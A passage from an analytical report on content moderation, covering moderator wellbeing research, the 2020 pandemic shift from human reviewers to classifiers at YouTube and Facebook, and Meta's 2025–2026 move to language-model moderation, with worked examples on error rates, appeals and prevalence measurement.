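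A more convincing study would assess recruits before their first shift, assign them at random to more or less distressing queues, and follow up with those who leave. A vendor that already rotates its staff could do this without exposing anyone to more distressing material than they would otherwise see.

### Whether classifiers spare moderators

Companies often present automation as a way to protect moderators, and it can spare them some repeated exposure to disturbing material. Once Meta has stored a copy of a murder video, its software can remove later uploads without anybody having to watch them. But software has taken over some kinds of moderation much more than others. On Facebook in the EU, it makes nearly all the removals for spam, which is rarely distressing to review, but few of those for violence and incitement.

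The share also varies by platform. According to *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), X reported removing more than two million hateful posts in 2024, and people had to deal with 99.75% of them, so automation spared moderators very little of this material.

Software can reduce the total harm and still make each moderator's day worse. Suppose a moderator reviews 1,000 posts a day, of which 100 are disturbing, and a new classifier handles 600 of the harmless posts and 40 of the disturbing ones. That leaves 360 posts, including 60 disturbing ones, so the disturbing share rises from 10% to nearly 17%.

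If the moderator now reviews only those 360 posts, she sees 40% less disturbing material. But if the company keeps her target at 1,000 and employs fewer people, she sees about 167 disturbing posts a day instead of 100. Fewer people are exposed, and each of them is exposed to more. (FanBase's opt-outs likewise shifted exposure onto colleagues.)

The evidence about which outcome is more common is thin and mostly indirect. Spence and DeMarco remark that AI filtering does little to limit exposure because moderators still have to review what it flags, but they didn't measure this. For *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 moderators, data labellers and testers of AI systems, interviewed 22, and held workshops with 14. Many felt pressure to work long hours because employers measured them by time or volume, and one described being told to view content on days when there wasn't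 enough to review. An employer that manages people this way is likely to fill any time that software frees up.

Moderators in the survey with longer exposure also tended to sleep worse. The correlation was 0.36 for weekly hours and 0.43 for hours without a break. If longer exposure causes worse sleep, a classifier would help most when the company uses the saved time for breaks or other work.

Classifiers create some exposure too, because people have to label disturbing examples before a model can learn from them. Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, note that companies often collect these labels separately from ordinary moderation. Some people do both jobs, including 24 of the 51 moderators in Zhang's survey. Zhang and colleagues also worry that generative AI will produce more content for people to check.

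Posts that are harder to judge may not be more harmful in themselves. *The role of decision making in the negative impact of content moderation*, a set of three experiments published in 2026, tested whether having to make decisions about disturbing images made viewing them worse. It didn't, and in one experiment people who only looked at the images felt worse afterwards than those who made decisions. This suggests a high share of difficult posts is less worrying than a high share of gruesome ones. However, the participants had no quota and no auditor checking their answers.

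A platform could answer much of this question from its own logs by counting how many disturbing items each moderator viewed in the months before and after a new classifier went live. It could then compare those counts with sick leave and resignations.

### Blurring, paraphrasing and imaginary glass

Another approach is to leave disturbing posts in the queue but change how they look. Das and colleagues tested six versions of a moderation screen on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Three showed images with no blur, moderate blur or strong blur. The other three started with a strong blur, which participants could adjust with a slider, remove permanently from small areas by clicking, or remove temporarily from an area by moving the mouse over it.

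Fixed blurring lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points when the blur was moderate and 27 points when it was strong. With the mouse-over version, accuracy and time taken were about the same as with no blur. In that group, 18% said the work would leave them emotionally drained, compared with 40% of those who saw the images unblurred. The share was highest with the clicking version, at 51%, perhaps because uncovering an image bit by bit was tedious.

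These are good results for such a simple change, but each person judged only nine images, three of them harmless, and was guessing how they would feel if this were their job. A moderator who reviews hundreds of images a day might soon tire of moving the mouse around, and some moderators in UNI's interviews had given up on blurring. *No Evidence of Protection* (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026) reports that more recent research on blurring and greyscale images found no reduction in harm.

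Park and colleagues tried something similar with text. Their tool, HateBuffer, hides the name of the group a comment attacks and rewrites the insults in milder language. In the full version, moderators can click to see the original words. Eighty people moderated comments for a fictional news site, some with the original text and others with different versions of the tool.

The participants who used HateBuffer rated the comments as less hateful, but they were no less tired or upset afterwards than those who read the originals. In interviews they still said it had acted as a buffer, which is a reason not to judge these tools by whether people like them. Each group had only about 20 people, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Accuracy was between 75% and 80% in every group, and recall was slightly higher with the versions that softened the insults. The lower hatefulness ratings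 might be a drawback on a platform where the penalty depends on how severe a comment seems.

McDonough and colleagues tested a technique from guides for journalists, in which viewers imagine a sheet of bulletproof glass between themselves and the screen. Among 202 people in a simulated moderation task, the technique made no detectable difference to anxiety, mood or unwanted memories of the images.

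Zhang and colleagues asked workers which tools they actually found useful. Controls for the speed of video and audio came first, with an average rating of 4.1 out of 5. More than a quarter of those surveyed couldn't turn off the video at all, and 24 of the 67 could but never did. All of them had access to professional support such as therapy, and 72% had used it. One disliked the sessions because they weren't allowed to discuss problems from outside work. Needs varied too much for one design to suit everyone, so it makes sense to offer several tools and let moderators choose. That choice means little if using a tool makes them miss their targets. (Four of the study's five authors worked at Microsoft, which has an interest in tools of this kind.)

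### The Facebook settlement and the unions' demands

In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had given them PTSD and other conditions. Split equally among the moderators covered, the money would have come to less than $4,800 each before legal costs. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the work had made them ill. Courts elsewhere have had to consider that question. Spence and DeMarco mention a Spanish ruling that a moderator's mental health condition was due to work, and lawyers for former moderators in Kenya have submitted psychiatric diagnoses in their case against Meta.

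How a court or a settlement defines the illness affects which moderators are compensated. In Gauthier's US sample, a scheme that paid everyone above the questionnaire's cut-off for PTSD would have compensated five moderators, while a scheme that required a current diagnosis by interview would have compensated only one. Neither would have covered a moderator with constant headaches and poor sleep but no PTSD.

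Unions want protections that apply before anyone gets that ill. UNI Global Union calls for limits on exposure to traumatic content, an end to unrealistic quotas, and mental health care that continues after a contract ends.

The evidence for limiting exposure is fairly good. Greater daily exposure was associated with more distress in both of Spence's surveys, and Gauthier and colleagues recommend limits even though hours didn't predict symptoms in their own data. The evidence about quotas is less direct, but moderators who feel bad about taking breaks are more distressed, and a quota is an obvious reason to feel bad about them. A limit on hours would also require a lower quota, because otherwise moderators would have to view the same material faster.

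Care after a contract ends is harder to evaluate because these studies didn't follow people who had left. It is still reasonable to demand, since symptoms can outlast a job and many vendors' contracts are short. Spence and DeMarco's results also suggest that the care should be independent of the employer. At the company they studied, 31% of moderators had at least some concern about whether its wellbeing service was confidential, and those moderators were more distressed than the rest.

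## Spring 2020, when platforms sent moderators home

In March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic closed offices, YouTube and Facebook sent moderators home and let classifiers make many of the decisions moderators had been making. This unplanned change is the closest thing there is to a test of what the moderators contributed. The evidence comes mainly from the companies' announcements and quarterly figures, and all of it concerns the software of 2020.

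### What changed in March

YouTube's software normally removed spam and copies of known violations by itself, and people checked most of the other videos it flagged. On 16 March, YouTube announced that the software would start removing some of those other videos without human review. YouTube expected the software to make mistakes, so it would not issue strikes for these removals unless it was highly confident that the video broke its rules. (YouTube closes a channel after three strikes within 90 days.) Uploaders could still appeal, but would wait longer for an answer. YouTube also said it might keep unreviewed videos out of search results and recommendations, a milder measure that its removal figures don't include.

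On the same day, Facebook (2020) announced that it would send home all the contract workers who reviewed content, on full pay. It did not expect this to affect users "in any noticeable way". Three days later it acknowledged that it would never review some user reports. People who objected to a removal could register their disagreement, but Facebook would probably not look at the post again.

On a press call that Facebook (2020) transcribed, Mark Zuckerberg explained why the company moved the review of content involving suicide and self-injury, child exploitation and terrorism from contractors to full-time employees. In an office, contractors had psychological support and compulsory breaks, which Facebook would struggle to enforce in their homes. Some queues also contained private information. Zuckerberg feared that isolation would harm users' mental health, and he wanted more people working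 on suicide prevention during the pandemic.

Some contractors would review less distressing material from home. Zuckerberg told reporters to look up Facebook's proactive rates to see what it was likely to miss. A proactive rate is the share of removed items that software finds before any user reports them. The rate for terrorist content was 98% or 99%, so he expected Facebook to miss little of it at first. He warned, though, that classifiers would get worse over time without people to train them.

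### YouTube's removals and appeals

YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes the company's two options. It could remove only what its remaining reviewers could check, which would keep accuracy high but leave more violations online, or it could remove more videos unchecked, including some harmless ones. It chose to remove more, and accepted particularly low accuracy for violent extremism and child safety. Some of the harmless videos it removed showed dares and challenges that might have endangered children.

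| YouTube | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated | About 41,000 | About 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 49% |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The removal counts come from Tubefilter (2020), the appeal counts from MyJoyOnline, and the second-quarter reinstatement count from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The first-quarter reinstatement count is based on YouTube's statement that 25% of appeals succeeded. TheWrap also reports that removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000.

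Comparing the total with the first quarter exaggerates the increase, because removals that quarter were unusually low. WARC, a marketing research company, put them about two million below normal. Compared with a normal quarter of roughly eight million removals, the increase was about 40%.

### How much error appeals reveal

A 49% success rate doesn't mean that half of the removals were wrong. People are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, and more than 97% of removals drew no appeal. But reinstatements, at 1.4% of removals, are only the errors that somebody complained about and a reviewer then recognised. If *e* is the share of removals that are wrong, *a* the share of wronged uploaders who appeal, and *c* the share of those appeals that reviewers grant, then:

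reinstatements / removals = *e* × *a* × *c*

If reviewers granted every deserving appeal and one in ten wronged uploaders appealed, 14% of YouTube's second-quarter removals were wrong, or about 1.6 million videos. If half of the wronged uploaders appealed instead, the figure is just under 3%. YouTube's figures don't include the share of wronged uploaders who appealed, so we can't tell from them which estimate is closer.

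The change between the quarters is more informative. If *a* and *c* stayed the same, the share of wrong removals roughly doubled. The true increase may have been larger, because a removal without a strike gives the uploader less reason to appeal. But it may also have been smaller, because YouTube put extra staff time into appeals, which may have helped reviewers recognise more of the mistakes.

The additional appeals point the same way. There were about 159,000 more appeals than in the first quarter and 120,000 more reinstatements. If the first quarter's appeals would have recurred with the same results, about 75% of the additional ones succeeded. (Some reinstatements may belong to appeals from the previous quarter, which would lower this figure.)

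Restored posts are a poor measure of wrongful removals when a company stops hearing appeals, as Facebook's figures for Instagram show. EFF, an American digital rights group, found that Instagram recorded no appeals in the second quarter of 2020. In the first quarter, Instagram had restored 690 of about 440,000 posts it had removed as terrorist content. In the second, it restored 70 of more than 380,000. It is much more likely that Instagram stopped finding wrongful removals than that they became about nine times rarer just as human review was cut back.

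Facebook restored 533,000 posts that it had removed as terrorist content, about 6% of the number it took down, compared with 3% in the first quarter. These restorations happened without an appeal, and Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* reported that Facebook's appeals were near zero in every category. This conflicts with EFF's explanation that Facebook differed from Instagram because its users could still appeal. Facebook may have discovered a faulty rule or a wrongly stored image and reversed the resulting removals in bulk. Such a check can find a mistake that software repeated thousands of times, but it is unlikely to find one activist's wrongly removed video.

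A single appeal can also reveal a type of error that an overall rate does not show. The Markup describes a case about a breast cancer awareness post that showed women's nipples. The Oversight Board, which Facebook appointed to review its removal decisions, restored the post and criticised Facebook's inaccurate automation.

### Where Facebook and Instagram removed less

Facebook's removals rose in some categories and fell sharply in others.

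| Category | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: suicide and self-injury | 1.3 million | 275,000 | −79% |
| Instagram: child nudity and sexual exploitation | 1 million | 479,000 | −52% |
| Facebook: suicide and self-injury | 1.7 million | 911,000 | −46% |
| Facebook: violent and graphic content | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | −41% |
| Facebook: child nudity and sexual exploitation | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | +10% |
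| Facebook: terrorism | 6.3 million | 8.7 million | +38% |
| Facebook: hate speech | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | +134% |

These counts include posts that Facebook covered with a warning as well as those it removed. In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, Guy Rosen (2020), Facebook's vice president of integrity, attributed the lower counts for suicide and self-injury, and for child nudity on Instagram, to having fewer reviewers. Facebook relied on people to judge such posts and to help improve its matching software. Rosen added that Facebook had dealt with the most harmful posts in these categories first. If so, the harm that slipped through grew by less than the counts suggest, because a mild post counts as much as a grave one.

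Suicide and self-injury was one of the categories that Zuckerberg had moved to full-time employees, and he had promised to assign more of them to it. Either the extra employees couldn't match the contractors' output, or he added fewer than he had hoped.

His advice about proactive rates didn't predict this drop either. In Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020), the rate for suicide and self-injury on Facebook is about 98% both before and after the moderators left. The rate stayed high because it is a share of the items Facebook acted on. It leaves out posts that neither software nor users find, so it can be high even when recall is poor.

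A high rate can also hide how much the software depends on people. Suppose moderators confirm 100 new images as violations, and matching software then removes nine copies of each. Software has made 900 of the 1,000 removals, or 90%. If moderators confirm only 50 images, total removals fall to 500, but software's share is still 90%.

### Why errors went in both directions

In YouTube's normal process, human reviewers cleared millions of videos every quarter that software had flagged. When the reviewers stopped, the company had to either remove flagged videos unchecked or leave them up, including those that broke its rules.

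In the earlier worked example, a platform that removed the whole queue without moderator review would catch 450 more violations but wrongly remove 94,905 more harmless posts. If it removed nothing, all 9,000 flagged violations would stay online.

A higher threshold is not a very good compromise. At the stricter setting in that example, the classifier flagged 7,000 violations and 9,990 harmless posts. If it removed them all without a moderator's review, it would catch fewer violations than the classifier and moderator caught together, and remove twice as many harmless posts.

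The better choice depends on the category. A wrongly removed prank video is a nuisance, and the uploader can ask for it back. A post about self-harm may be an account of recovery or a request for help, so a company has more reason to have a person read it before removing it. If nobody is available, enforcement falls. Facebook didn't explain its thresholds, so this is an inference from its results and from Rosen's account of where the company needed human reviewers.

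More automation doesn't always mean a lower threshold. Rosen attributed the rise in hate speech removals to expanded automation in Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian, better detection in English, and later improvements that also covered Burmese. A classifier that works in a new language can find more violations without becoming less precise in the languages it already covered. Facebook didn't publish its precision for either quarter, so outsiders couldn't tell how many of the 12.9 million additional posts broke its rules.

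Mark Scott and Laura Kayali's Politico report, *What happened when humans stopped managing social media content* (2020), described both kinds of error. Platforms closed scores of Syrian activists' accounts, often with no right to appeal, although campaigners and journalists used social media to document possible war crimes. In France, anti-racism campaigners saw over 40% more hate speech on Twitter, which had also turned to automation, and said that fewer than 12% of those posts were removed. Automatic removal could plausibly explain the Syrian closures, since footage of an atrocity can look much like propaganda for it. The French removal rate is harder to interpret without knowing what share of such posts Twitter removed before the pandemic.

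### What else could explain the figures

Moderators worked normally for most of the first quarter but were already going home in the last two weeks of March. This slightly contaminates the quarter as a baseline and would tend to make the effect of their absence look smaller.

Users changed their behaviour too. Facebook reported unprecedented growth in use, and people stuck at home may have posted different things as well as posting more. If isolation led to more posts about self-harm, as Zuckerberg feared, the fall in enforcement understates how much Facebook missed.

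Some of the fall may have been unrelated to the pandemic. According to Gizmodo, Facebook acted on 5 million suicide and self-injury posts in the last quarter of 2019, so the number had already dropped by about two thirds before the first full quarter without the usual moderators. Instagram's sharp drop is better evidence that the moderators mattered, because its number of actions, 1.3 million in early 2020, had not fallen from the previous quarter.

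Facebook didn't estimate the prevalence of violent and graphic content in the second quarter, which leaves the 41% fall in enforcement unexplained. An estimate might have helped to show whether people posted less of this content or Facebook detected less of it. Rosen wrote that the company had prioritized removing harmful content over measuring it. That was a defensible choice, but it meant that the shortage of reviewers also left less evidence of its effects.

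YouTube later released its own estimate of the share of views that went to rule-breaking videos, the violative view rate. BusinessWorld's *YouTube discloses prevalence of rule-breaking videos for first time* describes the rate as steady over the six quarters to the end of 2020. Nearly doubling removals therefore brought no visible drop in exposure. The extra videos removed may have been harmless or hardly watched, or the rate might have risen if YouTube had left them up. YouTube also acknowledges having too few people to rate all its samples in the two weeks either side of 1 April, so the estimate is weakest at the time of the change.

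The companies also decided what to count. YouTube's 6.1 million removals in the first quarter exclude 51.5 million videos it took down by closing whole channels. In June 2020, YouTube narrowed its count of appeals to those about removed videos, so older published totals aren't directly comparable with later ones.

### When moderators came back

On 21 April, Facebook said its offices were unlikely to return to normal soon and that a small number of reviewers would go back voluntarily to help with sensitive content. By August, many of its reviewers were working from home and a smaller number were in offices.

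Enforcement on Instagram then recovered. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*, reported 1.3 million actions against suicide and self-injury content for July to September, the same as before the pandemic. Actions against child nudity returned to 1 million. This is the best evidence that the loss of reviewers caused the declines, because the numbers fell when reviewers left and rose when some returned. It isn't conclusive, since Facebook was improving its software at the same time. Review capacity remained below normal, which suggests that a smaller workforce can sustain enforcement in these categories if it gives them priority.

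Hate speech removals on Facebook, by contrast, stayed at about 22 million. That supports Rosen's explanation that better software had produced the rise. If Facebook had temporarily lowered its standards for removal, the number would probably have fallen as reviewers returned.

YouTube brought back more reviewers in September because its software had removed too many videos. According to Tubefilter, YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that machines couldn't be as precise as people. The newspaper's article, quoted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2020), said a "significant proportion" of the removed videos had broken no rules.

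Scott and Kayali also spoke to three current and former moderators. One called the months away a welcome break from "back-breaking work". He said many contractors had already suspected they were training the machines that would replace them. By 2026, Meta was planning such a replacement.

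## Meta's replacement of moderators with language models, 2025 to 2026

In spring 2020 Meta lost most of its moderators at short notice and had to rely on its existing software. From 2025 it chose to transfer moderators' work to large language models in stages. By mid-2026 the models had reportedly taken over about half of the review requests that would otherwise have gone to people. Meta says the models make fewer mistakes than moderators do, while some of its employees say the models miss nuance and users now struggle to get mistakes corrected. Meta has published too little about its tests for outsiders to tell how far the two accounts conflict.

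### From clearing queues to cutting contracts

Meta said in late May 2025 that it was relying more on AI to enforce its content rules, according to the American public radio station WYSU (2025). TechRound describes Meta as reporting that, in the first quarter of that year, language models already did better than moderators in selected policy areas and took posts out of the review queue when they were highly confident the posts were harmless. This was a cautious way to start, since a model that only clears posts can't wrongly remove any. But its mistakes are hard to notice, because if it clears a real threat, the threat stays up and there is no removal to appeal.

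In December 2025 Meta was still describing tests of language models. In one, the models did better than both Meta's existing software and its human reviewers at spotting accounts impersonating celebrities, a common trick among scammers. Meta expected to move to such models over "the next few years".

On 19 March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy language models across its apps, in each case once they had consistently done better than its current methods, and would rely less on vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one such vendor. The models would take on repetitive reviews of graphic content, which should spare moderators some distressing material, and areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics.

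The Financial Times reported in June that the change was happening faster than this suggested. Its sources said that language models had replaced about half of human review requests, and that Meta planned to cut human review of some types of content by more than 90% by the end of the year. The sources expected the change to save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputed that cost was the reason and said the models did better work.

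Other outlets' summaries of the story disagree about when Meta reached the halfway point. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* puts it in 2025. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求*, a Chinese summary from 25 June 2026, quotes the sources as saying "this year". 2026 is almost certainly right, because Meta was still writing about tests in December 2025 and said in March 2026 that it was beginning to deploy the new systems. However, some of the queue-clearing counted towards the half may well date from 2025.

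A model that handles half of the requests probably does much less than half of the work. In the earlier example of a shift with 1,200 items that take ten seconds each and 300 that take 56 seconds each, a model that handles 750 of the easy items takes over half of the requests but only 26% of the review time. The remaining items take an average of 28 seconds each, compared with 19 for the whole shift.

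Contractors were the first to lose their jobs. Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports that Meta was letting some vendors' contracts lapse and had announced plans to lay off about a tenth of its own workforce. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reports that 720 jobs were at risk at one Dublin contractor that did moderation and AI training.

TikTok has made similar cuts. In July 2026 it announced plans to cut 300 jobs in Dublin, mostly in trust and safety, after several rounds of cuts to its moderation team in Singapore. TikTok cited new technology but also mentioned "business partnerships", so some of the Dublin work may go to people at vendors rather than software.

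### How a language model applies a written policy

Suppose a policy bans a slur except when someone quotes it to condemn it. An older classifier is trained on posts that people have labelled, not on the policy itself, so it learns the exception only if the labelled posts contain enough examples of it. If the company later decides to allow the slur in song lyrics too, people have to label new examples and engineers have to retrain the classifier.

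A language model can take the policy as input, along with the post and other context the company supplies, such as the account's profile or the comment the post answers. It then produces a verdict and can name the clause it applied. The company can change what the model allows, such as song lyrics, by adding a sentence to the instructions. The Decoder reports that older classifiers handled satire and changing language poorly, and that Meta expects language models to handle both better.

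Meta's AI systems can also combine clues that mean little separately. In one of Meta's examples, someone logged in to an account from a new place, changed the password and edited the profile. Each step looked harmless to a person reviewing the account, but the AI system detected a takeover. In another, it identified a fake sporting goods shop by the combination of a genuine logo, very low prices and an odd web address.

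A written policy still leaves gaps, which moderators have always filled with local practice, such as the team leader's test for choking images at Phoenix. A model also needs some basis for deciding these cases. According to Heise, Meta trained its models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, so they don't rely on the written policy alone. Appeals are a sensible source because somebody has already looked at each post twice. But they mostly concern posts that Meta removed, so they contain many examples of excessive removal and few of violations that everybody missed.

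Replacing thousands of moderators with one model also changes the pattern of mistakes. When two moderators interpret a policy clause differently, they make conflicting decisions, which may alert an auditor that the clause is unclear. A model that misapplies the clause can make the same mistake on every similar post, with no conflicting decisions to alert an auditor. Once the company finds the mistake, it can correct it everywhere at once.

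### What "13% fewer mistakes" could mean

Meta's main evidence for the change is its reply to the Guardian, which said that language models on average made 13% fewer mistakes than people "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more actual violations. If the models and the moderators judged the same posts, the moderators found at most 91% of the violations, because the models found 10% more and could not have found more than 100%.

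The first figure depends on what Meta counts as a mistake. Suppose moderators review 10,000 posts, including 1,000 violations. They find 800 of the violations and wrongly remove 100 harmless posts. A model that finds 10% more violations would find 880. The table shows two ways it could also make 13% fewer mistakes.

| | Moderators | Model, if only wrongful removals are mistakes | Model, if missed violations count too |
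|---|---|---|---|
| Violations found | 800 | 880 | 880 |
| Violations missed | 200 | 120 | 120 |
| Harmless posts removed | 100 | 87 | 141 |
| Share of removals that are wrong | 11.1% | 9.0% | 13.8% |

On the first reading, the model is better in every respect. On the second, it makes fewer total errors, 261 instead of 300, but removes 41% more harmless posts than the moderators did. The first reading fits Meta's wording better, since Meta lists the extra violations separately. But Meta's public statements don't define the term, and if the second reading is correct, employees who complain about harmless posts disappearing would be right.

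Meta doesn't say who supplied the correct answers or which reviewers the model beat. It says that it compares a system's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" before deployment. If these reviewers set the answers, the test measures agreement with them, much as a moderator's accuracy score measures agreement with an auditor. The model then presumably beat ordinary moderators, because it couldn't agree with the experienced reviewers more often than they agree with themselves. If it beat the experienced reviewers, someone else must have set the answers.

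If Meta used those moderators' everyday decisions, the model beat people who may have had 19 seconds for each post and no view of the surrounding conversation. That would be a fair comparison for a company choosing between the model and its present system, but it wouldn't show that the model beats moderators who have a minute for each post and can see the whole thread. Giving moderators that time and context is another way Meta could spend money on accuracy.

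The tests that Meta describes individually cover only a few kinds of content. In one, its systems found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower. In another, they stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, although Meta doesn't say how many harmless messages they blocked. User reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80%. All of these results concern deception or commercial sex, where a model can compare many accounts and spot a repeated pattern, and none concerns bullying or satire. If the average improvement is 13% and one area improved by 60%, others must have improved by less than 13%, or got worse.

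The same applies to languages. Meta's new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier coverage was around 80 languages. These figures don't measure accuracy. Suppose moderators make 100 mistakes, 90 in widely spoken languages and ten in small ones. If a model makes 72 and 15, it makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more in the small languages. Models are also hard to test in languages such as Maltese and Irish, for which Meta has hardly any moderators, because the correct answers would have to come from a handful of people or from another model.

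It is also unclear which model the figures describe. According to The Decoder, Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and had recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Meta gave the same 13% and 10% in June, July and November, and in November it called them the results of its "latest tests". Either the two models performed identically or Meta was repeating an old result.

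In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, who co-chair the Oversight Board, respond to the March announcement. They see potential benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in languages that Meta has neglected. But they warn that AI systems still handle sarcasm, humour and coded language poorly, and they urge Meta to publish test results showing how the models perform across cultures and in conflict zones. Results broken down by language and type of violation would settle much of the argument about the averages.

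### Wrongful bans and smaller teams

In March 2026 Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal, learned that Meta had marked her Facebook and Instagram accounts, with nearly a million followers, for deletion. Meta said she had broken its rules on fraud and deception. It rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, retells her case from the New York Times, along with that of Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY. After hackers seized Rodney's accounts, Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the newspaper intervened.

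Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, the cases are still evidence about Meta's appeals process, but not about how well language models decide whom to ban. Rodney couldn't reach anyone able to see that hackers had taken over her account, and replacing the tool that made the first decision wouldn't have changed that. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

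Meta's plans for appeals are ambiguous. In March it said that people would keep making the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts. Constantin describes the same plan as giving AI more power to handle appeals, and says the refusal Hanson received was automated. These descriptions could both be accurate if software handles the first appeal and a person reviews only the cases that go beyond that stage. A person would then never review the case of a user who appeals only once.

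The employees who complained to the Guardian in November about lost nuance, particularly outside English, also said that mistakes had become harder to correct. One said that even someone who knew a person at Meta would struggle to reach anybody who could help with a complicated case. Another had tried to raise a problem with certain teams and found they no longer existed. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the Guardian as reporting that some teams had lost half or two thirds of their staff.

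These employees can't tell whether the models make more mistakes overall. They are better placed to judge what happens after a mistake, which Meta's averages don't measure. A platform can make 13% fewer mistakes and still leave more of them uncorrected. For example, if moderators make 100 mistakes and the company later corrects 40, 60 remain, but if a model makes 87 and the smaller teams correct only 20, 67 remain.

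The complaint about appeals therefore doesn't depend on the models performing poorly. Meta could have used models for the first decision and kept the experienced staff who correct errors. An insider quoted by The Decoder said there wasn't enough oversight for such a fast rollout, and Heise reports that staff also complained that they had too few measures of the models' performance. Meta rejects that criticism.

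### Who measures the mistakes

Meta's integrity reports are the other place to look for the effects of the change. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), which came out in March and covers the end of 2025, says that of the hundreds of billions of posts on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1%. This sounds reassuring, but it mostly reflects how few posts Meta removes:

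share of all posts wrongly removed = share of posts removed × share of removals that are wrong

In the third quarter of 2025 Meta removed less than 1% of posts. Even if it had removed only 0.09% and every removal had been wrong, it could still have said that mistaken removals were below 0.1% of all posts. That limit also allows for many mistakes, because 0.1% of 200 billion posts is 200 million. According to the March report, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief part of the quarter, but mistaken removals still stayed below 0.1% of posts.

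Precision is a much better guide. Between the third quarter of 2025 and mid-2026, it rose from just over 87% to around 92% on Instagram, and from just over 90% to around 91% on Facebook. The Instagram rise supports Meta's case, although the company had also been trying to reduce wrongful removals by other means since January 2025. The Facebook rise can't show much either way, because if models replaced moderators in half of all removal decisions and made 13% fewer wrongful removals, a 10% error rate would fall only to about 9.4%.

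Meta's prevalence figures also depend on the people who label its samples. In the last quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta said prevalence "appeared to increase" because it had improved its reviewers' training and procedures, the same reason it gave for rises in the previous quarter. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) had reported a similar apparent rise two quarters earlier, which it also attributed to better measurement, and said that actual views had not gone up.

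Meta's explanation is believable, but it means that the earlier figures were too low by the new standard. Retraining labellers can therefore move a published figure as much as a real change on the platform might. Any comparison between moderators and models has the same weakness, because someone has to label the test posts too.

In the March report, Meta also announced that it had started using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. In those reports, nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributed the fall to language models that had closed gaps in its enforcement. Violent and graphic content rose on both platforms over the same months, which Meta attributed to world events.

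The models may well have reduced nudity, but if a similar model helped to label the sample, part of the fall could come from the measurement. Suppose ten in every 10,000 views are of posts that break the nudity rule, and a model can recognise the posts behind seven of those views. If it removes those posts and people label the sample, they find the other three views, and Meta reports 0.03%. If the same model labels the sample, it fails to recognise the posts it left up, and Meta reports 0%.

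Meta doesn't say who or what labelled the 2026 samples. In earlier quarters it pointed out measurement effects even when they made its figures look worse, so it might have mentioned one here if there had been one. The simplest safeguard would be to have both people and the model label the same sample for a few quarters and publish both results.

The newest figures also end too early to test what the employees said. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H2 2026* (2026) is named after the half-year in which it appeared, but its enforcement data end in June, so they don't cover the months in which Meta planned to cut human review of some content by more than 90%.

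### Human review under EU law

The European Union lets a platform remove a post or close an account by software alone. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives users a free way to complain about such decisions, but platforms must decide the complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff and not solely by automated means. Platforms must also tell a user whether they used automation in the original decision.

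"Supervision" could mean that a person reads every complaint, or that one person watches a dashboard while a model decides thousands. Under the first reading, someone in Hanson's position would get what she wanted, but under the second she would be treated much as Hanson was. Users in the EU can still go to an independent dispute body afterwards, whatever the platform tells them about further reviews.

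Meta would need relatively few people to read every complaint. Facebook users in the EU made 2.25 million complaints about removed content in the first half of 2025. At one minute each, reading them would take 37,500 hours, or the working time of just over 40 people for six months. At five minutes each, it would take about 200 people. Meta would need more in practice, to cover every language and people's holidays, but 200 is less than a third of the moderators it had for German alone that year.

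## Nairobi: labelling for Facebook and for ChatGPT

The language models that Meta is using in place of moderators were trained partly on moderators' past decisions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT also depend on people who judge disturbing material, though they do much of this work before the public uses the product. Sama, a San Francisco company that called itself an "ethical AI" business, did both kinds of work in Nairobi. It moderated Facebook for sub-Saharan Africa from 2019 to 2023, and for a few months in 2021 and 2022 its staff also labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

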